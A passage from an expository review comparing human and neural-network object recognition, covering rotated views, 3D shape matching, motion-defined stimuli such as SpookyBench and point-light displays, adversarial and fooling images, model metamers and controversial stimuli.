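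People who saw the images for 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the networks, but the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than with people's. People also did about equally well on the rotated images that EfficientNet got right and those it got wrong. All five networks labelled a stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, while most people recognised it. People who saw a jellyfish briefly tended to mistake it for a lampshade, which has a similar overall shape, while the networks got it right. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on details. This fits the experiments with rearranged silhouettes, but the researchers based it on their own inspection of examples, and they accept that a proper test would have to vary texture and structure independently.

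The objects that people missed at a glance often had their long axis pointing towards the viewer, or an identifying detail out of sight, such as the face of a watch. Structural-description theories predict difficulty in these cases. Turning an object in depth can hide the parts that identify it, which may also explain why people still had trouble at 150 milliseconds. Orientation made no difference to Harris's brief pictures, but those were rotated in their own plane, which hides nothing.

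### Matching unfamiliar shapes

A person who recognises an upturned wheelbarrow may be using what they know about wheelbarrows. To test shape perception while relying less on such knowledge, Bonnen and colleagues (2024) used an odd-one-out task with a correct answer. Two of the three images show the same object from different viewpoints, and the third shows a different object. Some objects are familiar, such as chairs and cars, and others are computer-generated abstract shapes. The researchers collected 35,000 answers from more than 500 people on about 2,000 sets of images.

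Because some participants had three options and others two, the researchers put all scores on a common scale:

normalised accuracy = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

Scores are normalised so that 0% is equivalent to guessing and 100% is perfect. With three options, a score of 40% means that 60% of answers were correct. People scored 78%. The best model, the largest version of DINOv2, reached 44% after the researchers trained a small classifier on its embeddings to tell "same object" from "different object".

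Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, then tested VGGT, a vision transformer built on DINOv2. In training, VGGT received several images of one scene, taken from different places, and learned to predict where each camera had been and how far away each visible point was. It had no training on the odd-one-out task and received no category labels during this stage.

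VGGT also outputs a confidence value for its depth estimate at every pixel, and the researchers used this to extract an answer. In simplified form, training makes the following quantity as small as possible at each pixel:

loss = confidence × error − α log(confidence)

The first term is large when the confidence is high and the estimate is wrong, and the second term penalises low confidence everywhere. For a given error, the loss is smallest when the confidence equals α ÷ error, so the network learns to output high confidence where it can estimate depth well. Two views of one object help it estimate depth because points in one image match points in the other. Images of two different objects should help less.

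The researchers ran every pair of images through VGGT and averaged the confidence over each pair. Suppose the values are 9 for images 1 and 2, 4 for images 1 and 3, and 5 for images 2 and 3. Averaging the two pairs that include each image gives 6.5 for image 1, 7 for image 2 and 4.5 for image 3. Image 3 counts as the odd one out because it has the lowest average.

With this method, VGGT reached a normalised accuracy of 83.0%. People scored 78.9%, and the difference was not statistically significant. DINOv2-Large, which provides VGGT's input features, scored 28.5%. This score can't be compared with the 44% from 2024, which came from a larger version of DINOv2 and a trained classifier.

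The gap between DINOv2 and VGGT may not be due only to training on several views. DINOv2 processed each image separately, and the researchers then compared the embeddings, whereas VGGT could compare two images directly as it processed them. The choice of layer may matter too. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, found that the middle layers of vision transformers, including DINOv2, do better on mental-rotation tasks than the final layers. Of the four networks trained on several views, only VGGT matched people, so such training is not always enough.

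The study also compared people's accuracy with VGGT's confidence. For each set of images, the researchers measured the gap between VGGT's confidence for the matching pair and its confidence for the other pairs, then sorted the trials by this gap into 30 groups. People were right 63.0% of the time in the group with the smallest gap and 92.5% in the group with the largest. Across the groups, the correlation between the gap and people's accuracy was 0.83.

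To compare VGGT with human reaction times, the researchers found the earliest of its 24 layers at which similarities between the images gave the right answer for a trial and stayed right in every later layer. People took about 3.2 seconds on the trials that VGGT solved in the earliest layers and up to 4.2 seconds on those it solved in the latest, with a correlation of 0.80 across groups.

Both correlations use averages over many trials, which removes most of the variation between individual trials. After the researchers controlled for confidence, the correlation between solution layer and reaction time was 0.16. The sample is large enough to distinguish this clearly from zero, but it corresponds to less than 3% of the remaining variance. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa point out that the same trials may be demanding for people and VGGT even if they solve them differently. People move their eyes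 back and forth between the images, while VGGT processes them in one pass.

*Can These Views Be One Scene?* (Paul, Kaushik and Yuille, 2026) tested VGGT and similar networks on photographs of unrelated scenes, repeated copies of one image and random noise. The networks could still produce dense 3D structure and apparent matches between the images, which is a reason not to treat VGGT's output as a judgement that two images show the same thing. This doesn't undermine the 83.0%, because the task requires only that confidence be higher for the matching pair than for the others. But if all three images showed different objects, the same method would still pick one as the odd one out.

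Ordinary image encoders still have trouble when the viewpoint changes a lot. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested whether these encoders could mark out objects in a new view using labelled reference views. Performance typically declined as the new view got further from the reference views, as one would expect of a system that compares views.

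### Judging how far an object has turned

Vision-language models can detect that an object has turned but mostly can't determine how far. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of these models on photographs of 73 products on a turntable. The models received two or more photographs of an object and answered questions about how it had turned around its vertical axis.

| Question | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.4 | People | Chance |
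|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 87.8% | 97.9% | 100% | – |
| By less than 90°, exactly 90° or more? | 37.9% | 40.3% | 93.3% | 33.3% |
| By a small, medium or large angle? | 40.5% | 53.1% | 88.9% | 33.3% |
| By which of nine angles? | 21.7% | 34.6% | 56.5% | 11.1% |

People's mistakes about the exact angle were usually small, such as taking 30° for 45°. Three open models that the researchers examined closely answered 0°, 90° or 180° at least 91.8% of the time. The models gave nearly the same set of answers when the researchers removed the photographs, so the preference for these angles comes largely from the models' language side. The photographs mainly helped the models recognise when the object had not turned.

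The models contained some of the missing information. Wang, Cai and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, and these classified small, medium and large turns considerably more accurately than the models' answers did. Adding a small program that decoded this information and gave it back to the model as text raised average scores across the benchmark by 7.9 to 12.6 percentage points. The newest model in the comparison was GPT-5.4, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

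Imagining a rotation is harder still for the smaller models. The word "NOW", for example, reads "MON" upside down. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on short strings like this. Most could read both the original and the upside-down version, but when they saw only the original, the best of them predicted the upside-down reading 6.14% of the time. The models also did badly when they received the string as plain text, so the difficulty isn't only visual.

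### Which of these abilities classification needs

To classify objects from unusual viewpoints, a network has to give a cat the same label from every side. It doesn't have to estimate how far the cat has turned or predict how the cat would look upside down. It would need those abilities only if recognition required mental rotation, and evidence from some neurological patients suggests that it doesn't.

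Harris reviews cases of people who can name turned objects but can't tell which way up they are, usually after damage to the right parietal lobe, an area towards the back of the brain. One patient, N.L., named objects without error in every orientation tested, and was just as fast when they were turned. When he copied a drawing of a bus lying on its side, he drew it upright. Another, E.L., easily recognised turned line drawings but had great difficulty with turned silhouettes, although he could name upright ones. He seems to have recognised turned objects by features inside the outline. It isn't known whether the other patients did the same, but his case shows that a person can recognise turned objects without relying much on their overall shape.

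A vision-language model's poor estimates of angles are therefore weak evidence about whether it treats two views of a cat as similar. Scores for matching unfamiliar shapes are weak evidence too, because matching in some ways requires the opposite of classification. In one part of the test, the two objects always belonged to the same class, such as two different chairs. An observer had to ignore the change of viewpoint and notice the differences between the objects, which a classifier should ignore. DINOv2 might still recognise a chair from below despite its low score, and VGGT's high score does not show that it could tell a chair from a table.

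## Recognising moving objects

When a cat walks across a room, people see the same cat throughout. A classifier that processes a film one frame at a time has to give each frame the same label without information from the others. Motion can also be the only clue to what something is, as with a camouflaged animal that people notice only when it moves. Keeping a label steady and recognising something by its motion are separate abilities, and networks have failed at them for different reasons.

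### Labels that change between similar frames

An image classifier run on a film, as in Piekniewski's tests with street videos, may change its label between two frames that look the same. In 2018 Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss found that moving a still picture by a single pixel, or changing its size slightly, could completely change a CNN's answer. In 2019 Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues tested classifiers on 3,139 sets of very similar video frames, counting a set as correct only if the network labelled every frame in it correctly. The median drop in accuracy was 16 percentage points on one collection and 10 on the other. This rule is strict, since a network that mislabels 1% of frames at random would fail on about 18% of sets of 20 frames.

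The one-pixel effect arises when a CNN shrinks its feature maps by discarding some of the values. It is surprising because the network applies the same filters everywhere, so shifting a picture should only shift its features. If a row of values is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the network keeps the first of every two, the result is 0, 0, 0. If the picture moves by one pixel, the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the result is 1, 1, 1. ResNet-50 halves the width of its maps five times, so only a shift by a multiple of 32 pixels is sure to leave the final values intact.

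Averaging each value with its neighbour before discarding any gives 0.5 everywhere in both cases. Richard Zhang showed in 2019 that this kind of blur makes a CNN's answers steadier. Azulay and Weiss considered it a partial remedy at best, because they also blamed the training photographs. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle and at a standard size, so a network learns to ignore small shifts only in pictures framed this way.

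The network's label can change between two frames even when their embeddings are very similar. If "cat" has a probability of 0.41 and "fox" 0.40, a tiny change in the embedding is enough to make "fox" the top label.

More recent results suggest that ordinary movement is now a fairly small problem. Abbas and Deny's networks lost little accuracy on videos people filmed while walking around objects. In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that video models were good at recognising a moving object's appearance, such as its colour, even when they got its direction wrong. Neither study measured how often labels change from frame to frame, and recent measurements for vision-language models are hard to find.

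### Common fate and point-light displays

The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century described the principle of common fate, that people see things that move together as belonging together. In 1973 the psychologist Gunnar Johansson showed that people can do this with very little information. His films reduced a moving person to a few points of light at the main joints. A single frame looks like scattered dots, but viewers of the film see someone walking. Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, cite evidence that even newborns are sensitive to such displays. Practice is therefore a less likely explanation for this ability than for recognising drawings.

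Point-light displays do not isolate motion completely, because the dots in each frame also show a posture. Han, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Flow Snapshot Neurons in Action*, tested people on a version in which every dot jumps to a random place on its limb in each frame. The dots then no longer follow the limb's movement, but people still recognised many of the actions, presumably from the sequence of postures.

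Other experimenters hide the posture by covering the background with dots as well. *Object segmentation from common fate* (Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge, 2024) describes an earlier study in which people classified animals and objects in such videos, although the individual frames were uninformative.

### Minimal videos

In everyday life, people can usually use both shape and motion to recognise what they see. Ben-Yosef, Kreiman and Ullman (2021), in *What Can Human Minimal Videos Tell Us About Dynamic Recognition Models?*, looked for clips in which people need both. They started with films of actions such as rowing and mopping, cut out a region of 50 by 50 pixels from two to five frames, and played the frames in a loop. They then made the clip smaller, coarser or one frame shorter, and asked 30 new viewers to describe each version. They stopped when they reached a "minimal video", a clip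 that more than half of the viewers could recognise, but that half or fewer could recognise after any further reduction.

The 20 minimal videos had two frames each, on average only about 20 pixels wide.

| Version | Viewers who recognised it |
|---|---|
| Original film | 94% |
| Minimal video | 71% |
| Cropped or coarser | 29% |
| One frame removed | 16% |

Some drop is inevitable because the researchers selected clips that fell below 50% when reduced, but its size is still striking. The two frames were nearly identical, so removing one removed little besides the motion. Cropping a clip kept most of the motion, so motion alone was not enough for recognition either.

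Video networks of the time did not behave this way. In one example, 75% of people named the action, but the correct answer was not among the network's top ten answers. The researchers then trained a network on 25 clips like the minimal rowing video and 10,000 clips of other things. It learned to pick out rowing fairly well, but its scores differed much less between minimal videos and the reduced versions than people's did. The networks date from 2014 to 2018, so the result is better evidence about people than about current models.

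### How to compute motion energy

Tangemann and colleagues looked for a model that can separate a moving object from its background in random dots, as people can. They used one that the neuroscientists Eero Simoncelli and David Heeger published in 1998 to explain recordings from MT, a motion-sensitive area of the brain. It is a motion-energy model, a type that treats a film as a block whose dimensions are width, height and time. A moving dot leaves a slanted track through the block, and the slant gives its direction and speed.

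A simplified version needs only two frames and one row of pixels, each either white (+1) or black (−1):

1. Add each pixel in the first frame to the pixel one place further right in the second frame. This is a filter for rightward motion. The filter for leftward motion uses the pixel one place further left.
2. Square each sum, so that black and white dots count equally. If the pattern has moved one place to the right, the rightward filter always adds two equal pixels and gives 4. The leftward filter adds pixels that match only by chance, so it gives 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, or 2 on average.
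3. Average the squares over a small neighbourhood to even out the chance matches.
4. Divide each result by the total for all filters, so that faint and bold patterns give the same answer.

| What the dots do | Rightward energy | Leftward energy | Rightward share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Move left | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Stay still | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Change at random | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

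If the dots inside a cat's outline move right and those outside move left, the map of rightward shares has a cat-shaped region of 0.67 surrounded by 0.33, although neither frame alone shows a cat.

The full model uses nine frames, smoother filters for many directions and speeds, and five image sizes. A small window on a long edge shows only the motion at right angles to that edge, so a second stage combines several such measurements to find the one velocity that fits them all.

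### Motion energy against optical flow

Most programs that find moving objects in films use optical flow, a map of how far and in which direction each point moves between two frames. Deep networks estimate it by computing features for each frame separately and then matching them. Tangemann and colleagues compared the motion-energy model with 40 versions of such networks. Each model's output went to the same small network, which learned to mark the moving object in 901 realistic computer-generated films. They then replaced the films with random dots that moved in the same way, and scored the overlap between the marked region and the object's true region from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match.

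| Source of the motion map | Realistic films | Random dots |
|---|---|---|
| Motion-energy model | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| GMFlow, the best flow network on dots | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| FlowFormer++, the best on realistic films | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Motion-energy design trained from scratch | 0.59 | 0.03 |

The flow networks did better than the motion-energy model on realistic films but lost most of their ability when the familiar surfaces were removed. Without those surfaces, they still did worse than the motion-energy model when given the same nine frames. In a separate test, 12 people watched one-second clips of a shape moving among random dots and then chose which of two shapes they had seen. The participants clearly outperformed every flow network, while the motion-energy model did as well as the best of them.

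Removing the averaging in step 3 lowered the model's score on dots from 0.60 to 0.42, and removing the division in step 4 lowered it to 0.02.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to the sceptical argument. The motion-energy model is a small CNN whose filters the researchers copied from the 1998 model. When they let the same CNN learn its filters from the realistic films, it did poorly on random dots. A CNN can therefore generalise to random dots, but this one did not learn to do so through ordinary training. Tangemann and colleagues leave open how much of this ability people learn and how much is innate.

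### SpookyBench

Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, made the best-known test of this kind for vision-language models, SpookyBench, and later extended it to newer models. Of its 451 videos, 210 hide a word, 184 an object and 57 a moving scene. Every frame consists of black and white speckles. To hide a word, the program fills the letters with random noise that slides in one direction and the background with separate noise that slides the opposite way. The letters stand out when the video plays, but a paused frame looks like random noise. In the moving scenes, the noise slides only where the brightness of the original film's depth map falls within a chosen range, and stays still elsewhere.

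Six people typed what they saw and were right 98% of the time. All 29 models scored 0%, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The models' instructions stated that the content was visible only through changes over time. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help, and neither did scoring their answers more leniently. The Qwen models tended to reply "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the video contained.

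Upadhyay and colleagues also trained two vision-language models for the task on up to 1,100 videos, but both still scored 0% on new ones. In an easier task, models had to tell videos with a hidden shape from plain noise. V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, and DINOv3, trained on still images, reached about 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers see these failures as evidence that the architectures cannot extract such patterns. But the two networks barely exceeded chance even on their training videos. Large networks can usually memorise a few hundred examples, even ones with no pattern to learn, so the low training accuracy points to a problem with the training or the input as much as to a missing ability. DINOv3 also processes each frame separately, so it was a poor candidate for detecting motion.

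### Explanations for the zero

A model might fail because it receives too few frames. Upadhyay and colleagues tested three people and four of the models on 120 of the videos at different frame rates.

| Frames per second | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 13% | 59% | 95% | 96% |
| Each of four models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that frame rate does not explain the gap. This holds only if the models processed every frame, and many video models limit the number of frames they accept. In Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, for example, the open models received 64 frames per video. With that limit, a model would receive an average SpookyBench video at about nine frames per second, a rate at which people also start to have serious trouble.

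Loss of detail is another possibility. The speckles are only one to three pixels wide, so video compression and shrinking the frames can blur them. V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3 worked at 256 by 256 pixels, but the original frames were 960 by 540. If the researchers shrank the whole frame to fit, each new pixel averaged about eight original ones. That would weaken the pattern, though it probably wouldn't erase it in videos with larger speckles.

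Sethuraman and colleagues found a more specific cause in one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its image encoder takes frames in pairs and applies almost the same filter to both, so it roughly averages them. In the two-frame example above, that means adding each pixel to the one at the same place in the next frame. Dots moving right and dots moving left then both give an average energy of 2, so the hidden shape disappears. The encoder also processes each pair separately, so the language model that follows can compare only summaries of the pairs. Nobody outside the companies can inspect GPT-4o or Gemini in this way, so their scores of zero may have a different cause.

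A test with very few frames also suggests that frame limits are not the whole explanation. Sethuraman and colleagues cut a picture into quarters and showed them either together in one image or one after another as a four-frame video. The questions required information from more than one quarter. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76% with the single image and 40% with the video, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48% and 4%. People's scores fell only from 96% to 84%. The test measures combining frames rather than seeing motion, but a model that can't combine frames will struggle to see motion.

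In the most useful experiment for the question of similarity, Upadhyay and colleagues did the motion processing for the models. They used a standard optical-flow program to calculate where the direction of movement changed, and drew these boundaries onto the noisy frames.

| Model | Words | Objects | Moving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original videos | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, boundaries drawn in | 51% | 71% | 2% |
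| GPT-4o, original videos | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, boundaries drawn in | 56% | 83% | 4% |

GPT-4o named most of the objects when it was given an outline. Its score of zero on the original videos is therefore weak evidence that it judges similarity differently, because it never found a shape to compare. The optical-flow program processed the videos before the model had dropped any frames or detail, so it is still unclear why the model failed to find the shape. The moving scenes remained hard, probably because limbs moving in different directions break the outline into fragments.

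### Direction of movement

Some video models have trouble telling which way an object is moving, even when it is plainly visible. Lee and colleagues showed models a single object moving left, right, up or down and asked for its direction. The synthetic videos ranged from coloured shapes on plain backgrounds to cut-out photographs of objects on natural scenes. The real videos came from three existing collections.

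| Model | Synthetic videos | Real videos |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57% | 54% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 26% | 43% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B after training on direction | 86% | 65% |

The researchers examined the internal processing of LLaVA-Video-7B to find where it lost the information about direction of motion. On the simplest videos, a small classifier could identify the direction from the image encoder's output 99.8% of the time, and about 95% of the time at the point where the model produces its answer. The model itself answered correctly only 27.6% of the time because it did not connect the information it had to the right words.

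Training on 100,000 simple synthetic videos largely fixed this. The best version was also trained to predict how the object moved from each frame to the next. It improved on real videos too, although it had trained only on synthetic ones.

These findings are consistent with the SpookyBench result. A yellow circle is visible in every frame, so a model can work out its direction from its first and last positions, but in moving noise no single frame shows where anything is. Camera movement seems to be harder to recognise than the movement of one object. Sethuraman and colleagues asked eight models whether the camera had panned left or right, tilted up or down, or zoomed in or out. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 24%, compared with 17% for guessing and 98% for people. Even a classifier trained on the output of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder could barely detect the camera's movement.

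### Newer models and models built for motion

The newest scores come from *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. The researchers made 600 three-second videos of words, rotating objects and human actions, all hidden among moving dots. People chose the right answer from six options 99.6% of the time. The best AI agent, a model that operates a web browser, scored 16.8%, no better than guessing. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but stronger models had overtaken all three by late 2026.

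The agents saw the videos through screenshots, so they may never have received two consecutive frames. Zhang and colleagues also made versions without the moving background, which show that the browser and the answer format were not the main difficulty. But removing the background can also make the target visible in a single screenshot, so we can't tell from this control whether the agents were unable to use motion or lacked the frames to do so. The result matters for website security but is weaker evidence about how the models see.

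Frame limits also make it harder to interpret Kadambi and colleagues' September 2025 test of point-light displays. Six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, chose which of three actions a display showed. They scored between 34% and 41%, close to the chance level of 33%, while two people scored 93%. But the models usually received only eight consecutive frames of 128 by 128 pixels. At 30 frames per second, that is about a quarter of a second, hardly enough to tell dancing from walking. Han and colleagues found that people choosing among ten options recognised more than 40% of actions from only three frames of a six-dot display, but those frames were spread over the whole clip.

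Han and colleagues also built a network, Motion Perceiver, that does generalise from ordinary videos to dots. It uses a vision transformer to describe small patches of each frame, then calculates how matching patches move through the clip. It classifies the action from these movements alone, partly by comparing them with six typical patterns it has learned. After training only on ordinary videos of ten actions, it correctly classified 69% of six-dot displays, compared with 10% for guessing. A later version came close to human accuracy.

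This success is compatible with the flow networks' failure on random dots, because a point-light display has a blank background and every dot is easy to see. The Motion Perceiver generalised less well on a larger collection with 60 actions, where it recognised 20% of the six-dot displays, while six standard video networks scored between 2% and 7%.

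## Images constructed to separate networks from people

In the tests so far, experimenters chose a kind of image, such as sketches or moving dots, and then measured how networks did on it. They can also use a computer program to search for individual images that a network and a person respond to differently. The program can look for two images that people treat as the same but the network treats as different, or the reverse.

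### Adversarial and fooling images

An adversarial image is designed to make a network give a wrong answer. In the best-known type, a program starts with a photo that the network labels correctly and changes many pixels very slightly, each in the direction that favours a wrong label. The effects add up, so if an image has 150,000 colour values and each change moves the scores by 0.0001 from "cat" towards "fire screen", the total shift is 15, enough to turn near-certainty about one label into near-certainty about the other. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues made a network label a panda "gibbon", although the altered photo still looks like the same panda to people.

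Fooling images are patterns that show no familiar object but that networks confidently label as one. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced them with an evolutionary algorithm, which varies pictures at random and keeps those the network labels most confidently. AlexNet labelled a round golden blob "bagel". Other patterns look like television static to people, but networks label them "robin" or "armadillo".

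Part of this confidence comes from the softmax, which depends only on the differences between the labels' scores. If "bagel" scores 12 points more than each of the other 999 labels, its probability is 0.99, whether the scores are 12 and 0 or 2 and −10. A high probability therefore means only that the picture fits one label better than the others, and the fit may still be poor.

### Can people guess the networks' labels?

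Researchers had mostly assumed that people would never agree with the labels networks give to adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this assumption in eight experiments on five sets of images. They told participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the name it had chosen. In one experiment they instead asked "What is this?" and got much the same result.

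Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants agreed with the network more often than chance. The following year, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers used the same data to calculate how often the average participant agreed with the network (*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*).

| Images and choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
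| Fooling patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Television static, eight pictures | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photos with a small patch of noise | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface | 83% | 60% | 50% |

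The two measures differ most in the test with 48 labels and 48 pictures. A participant who matched the network on two pictures counted as agreeing, and so did half of those who matched it on one. By this rule, 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 participants in the two versions of this test matched it on even half of the pictures. Still, agreement on 10% of the pictures is about five times what guessing would give, so there is some agreement to explain.

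Dujmović and colleagues traced most of the agreement to a minority of the pictures. One pattern labelled "chain-link fence" looks like a chain-link fence, while agreement on 21 of the 48 pictures was at or below chance. In a new experiment, they showed people ten of the patterns with four possible labels for each. The network had labelled one of these, a glowing orange curve, "volcano". When the other three labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other labels were things with similar features, such as a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, they chose it 28.5% of the time, and guessing would give 25%.

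Agreement between people and the network depended just as much on the choice of picture. The researchers compared the patterns that people had rated most and least like the named object, both made by the same algorithm for the same label. Agreement was well above chance for the most similar pattern and below chance for the least similar, though the network was equally confident about both. People did no better than guessing on any of the static-like images that the researchers generated themselves.

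In the networks' defence, Zhou and Firestone argue that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, but a classifier's output can't show the difference. On this view, the same things are alike for people and networks, but the network has to report a faint likeness as if it were a recognition. The experiment with harder labels counts against this for many of the patterns. If the orange curve looked more like a volcano than like anything else, adding "table lamp" to the list of labels should have made little difference. It seems that the colour and the curve only narrow down the options for people, but are enough for the network to choose a label.

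Zhou and Firestone also argue that invisible changes, like those to the panda, reveal little about how people classify, because the eye may not detect them. Some are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. Dujmović and colleagues correctly reply that networks also fail on changes anyone can see, such as an object in an unusual pose, but this does not answer the argument about invisible changes.

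### Small changes that sway people

People do pick up some of these changes when tested with a more sensitive method. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two versions of one photo, for example of an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. One version had small changes that push networks towards "cat", and the other had changes that push them towards a different label, such as "truck". People could look for as long as they liked. Neither version looked much like a cat, so the omelette itself gave people no reason to choose one over the other.

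People tended to choose the version that the networks would have chosen. When no colour value had changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, they did so 52% of the time, a tiny but statistically reliable effect. It grew with larger changes. A network that was not used to create the images made the expected choice 85.3% of the time.

Simple distortion can't explain the result, because people gave different answers about the same pair of images when the question changed from "more like a cat" to "more like a truck". The researchers conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in photographs. But the effect is much weaker in people, who made few errors when they just had to name the object, even with changes of up to 16 levels.

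In adversarial training, a program keeps making adversarial versions of the training photos, and the network learns to give them the original label. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that small image changes computed from networks trained this way can strongly alter which category people see, whereas those computed from ordinary networks cannot. Human category perception is therefore less stable than the usual contrast with networks suggests.

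### Metamers

All of these experiments depend on labels or on choices between labels. Metamers test more directly what a network treats as the same. The term comes from research on colour vision, where two physically different lights can look identical because they have the same effect on the eye. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created metamers for networks as follows:

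1. Run a photo, say of a cat, through the network and record the response of one layer.
2. Run an image of random noise through the network and record the same layer's response.
3. Adjust the noise image a little so that its response moves closer to the photo's, and repeat until the two are nearly equal.
4. Show people the finished image and have them say what it is.

This is possible because layers discard information. If a layer only averages neighbouring pixels, the pairs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) both become 0.5, and no later layer can recover the difference. Two images that match at one layer therefore match at all later ones and get the same label.

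The link to similarity is exact in the generalised context model. Two images with equal embeddings are at distance 0 on every dimension, so their similarity is exp(0) = 1 whatever the attention weights. Peterson and colleagues brought a network's similarities closer to people's by weighting its dimensions differently, but no choice of weights can separate a pair of metamers. (In practice the match is approximate, with correlations close to 1.)

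About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw each image briefly and chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be correct about 6% of the time. Feather and colleagues did not require the metamer to look identical to the photo, because a network that only has to recognise cats can discard details that people notice.

| Networks | How well people recognised the metamers |
|---|---|
| Ten with ordinary training | Well for early layers, then less and less, down to about chance for the last |
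| Four trained without labels | Much the same, though some did better in the middle layers |
| Two trained on repainted pictures | No better than with ordinary training |
| AlexNet, altered to blur its feature maps before shrinking them | Much better for middle layers, but little better for the last |
| Several with adversarial training | Better for late layers, but still worse than natural photos |

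Many of the late-layer images look like noise to people, although the network labels them as reliably as the original photos. Training on repainted pictures makes networks rely much more on shape, but it did not reduce this mismatch, so a preference for texture can't be the whole explanation.

The procedure favours strange images because it starts from noise, but the images that produce the same response in the network also include recognisable ones, such as the original photo. One could call the network's failure a gap in training, since a network trained only on photographs was never trained to tell a cat from static. When Feather and colleagues steered the search towards smoother images, people recognised more of them, but not as many as when the networks had been adversarially trained. Whatever the cause, the late layers of these networks respond almost identically to the noise and the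 cat.

Most of what makes the images unrecognisable seems to be specific to each network. Other networks also failed on the late-layer metamers of an ordinary ResNet-50, and across all the models, people and other networks did badly on the same sets of metamers. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) generated images that matched the responses of several networks at once. Groups of CNNs produced recognisable images even from late layers, but groups of vision transformers did not. The study tested no people, so "recognisable" here means that other networks gave the right label.

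People might have private metamers too, which nobody can generate without measuring a brain's responses. If so, any recognition system could show the same mismatch. Feather and colleagues think this probably doesn't fully explain the mismatch, because changes in the networks' training and design removed part of it. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) focuses on human perception, generating new versions of a scene and looking for those that people mistake for the one they saw before.

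A network could pass the metamer test without being human-like. A program that copied its input would pass, because the only image that produced the same output as a photo would be the photo itself.

### Controversial stimuli

Metamers and adversarial images expose one network at a time. To find out which of several networks is closest to people, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, generated images on which two networks disagree and let people decide. If the aim is an image that network A reads as a 7 and network B as a 3, the basic score is

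controversy = min(P_A(7), P_B(3))

An image's score is the lower of two probabilities: the one network A gives to "7" and the one network B gives to "3". If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.8. If B also favours "7" and gives "3" only 0.1, the score is 0.1. A program starts with an image of noise and adjusts it to raise the score. People can't agree with both networks, so every successful image counts against at least one of them, and the experimenter doesn't have to assume a correct answer beforehand.

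Golan and colleagues compared nine models on handwritten digits and seven on small photos of animals and vehicles. In the digit experiment, 30 people looked at 820 images and rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. Of these images, 720 were controversial, meaning they were made so that two models would classify them differently. When both models were ordinary classifiers, people usually saw no digit, which is evidence against both as models of human perception.

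This result also limits how much the softmax can explain. The researchers had changed the networks' final step so that every digit could receive a low probability. Some networks, including one also trained on pictures without digits, still classified meaningless patterns as digits.

A generative model best predicted people's answers about digits. It learns what 3s and 7s each look like and compares how well each description fits the image, whereas an ordinary classifier learns only what separates a 3 from a 7. For the small photos, a hybrid of the two approaches did best. Neither model reached the noise ceiling, the best score possible given that people disagree with one another. On ordinary digits and photos, some of the plain classifiers predicted people's answers better than these models did, so a ranking based on normal test images would have been different.

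### Whether newer networks do better

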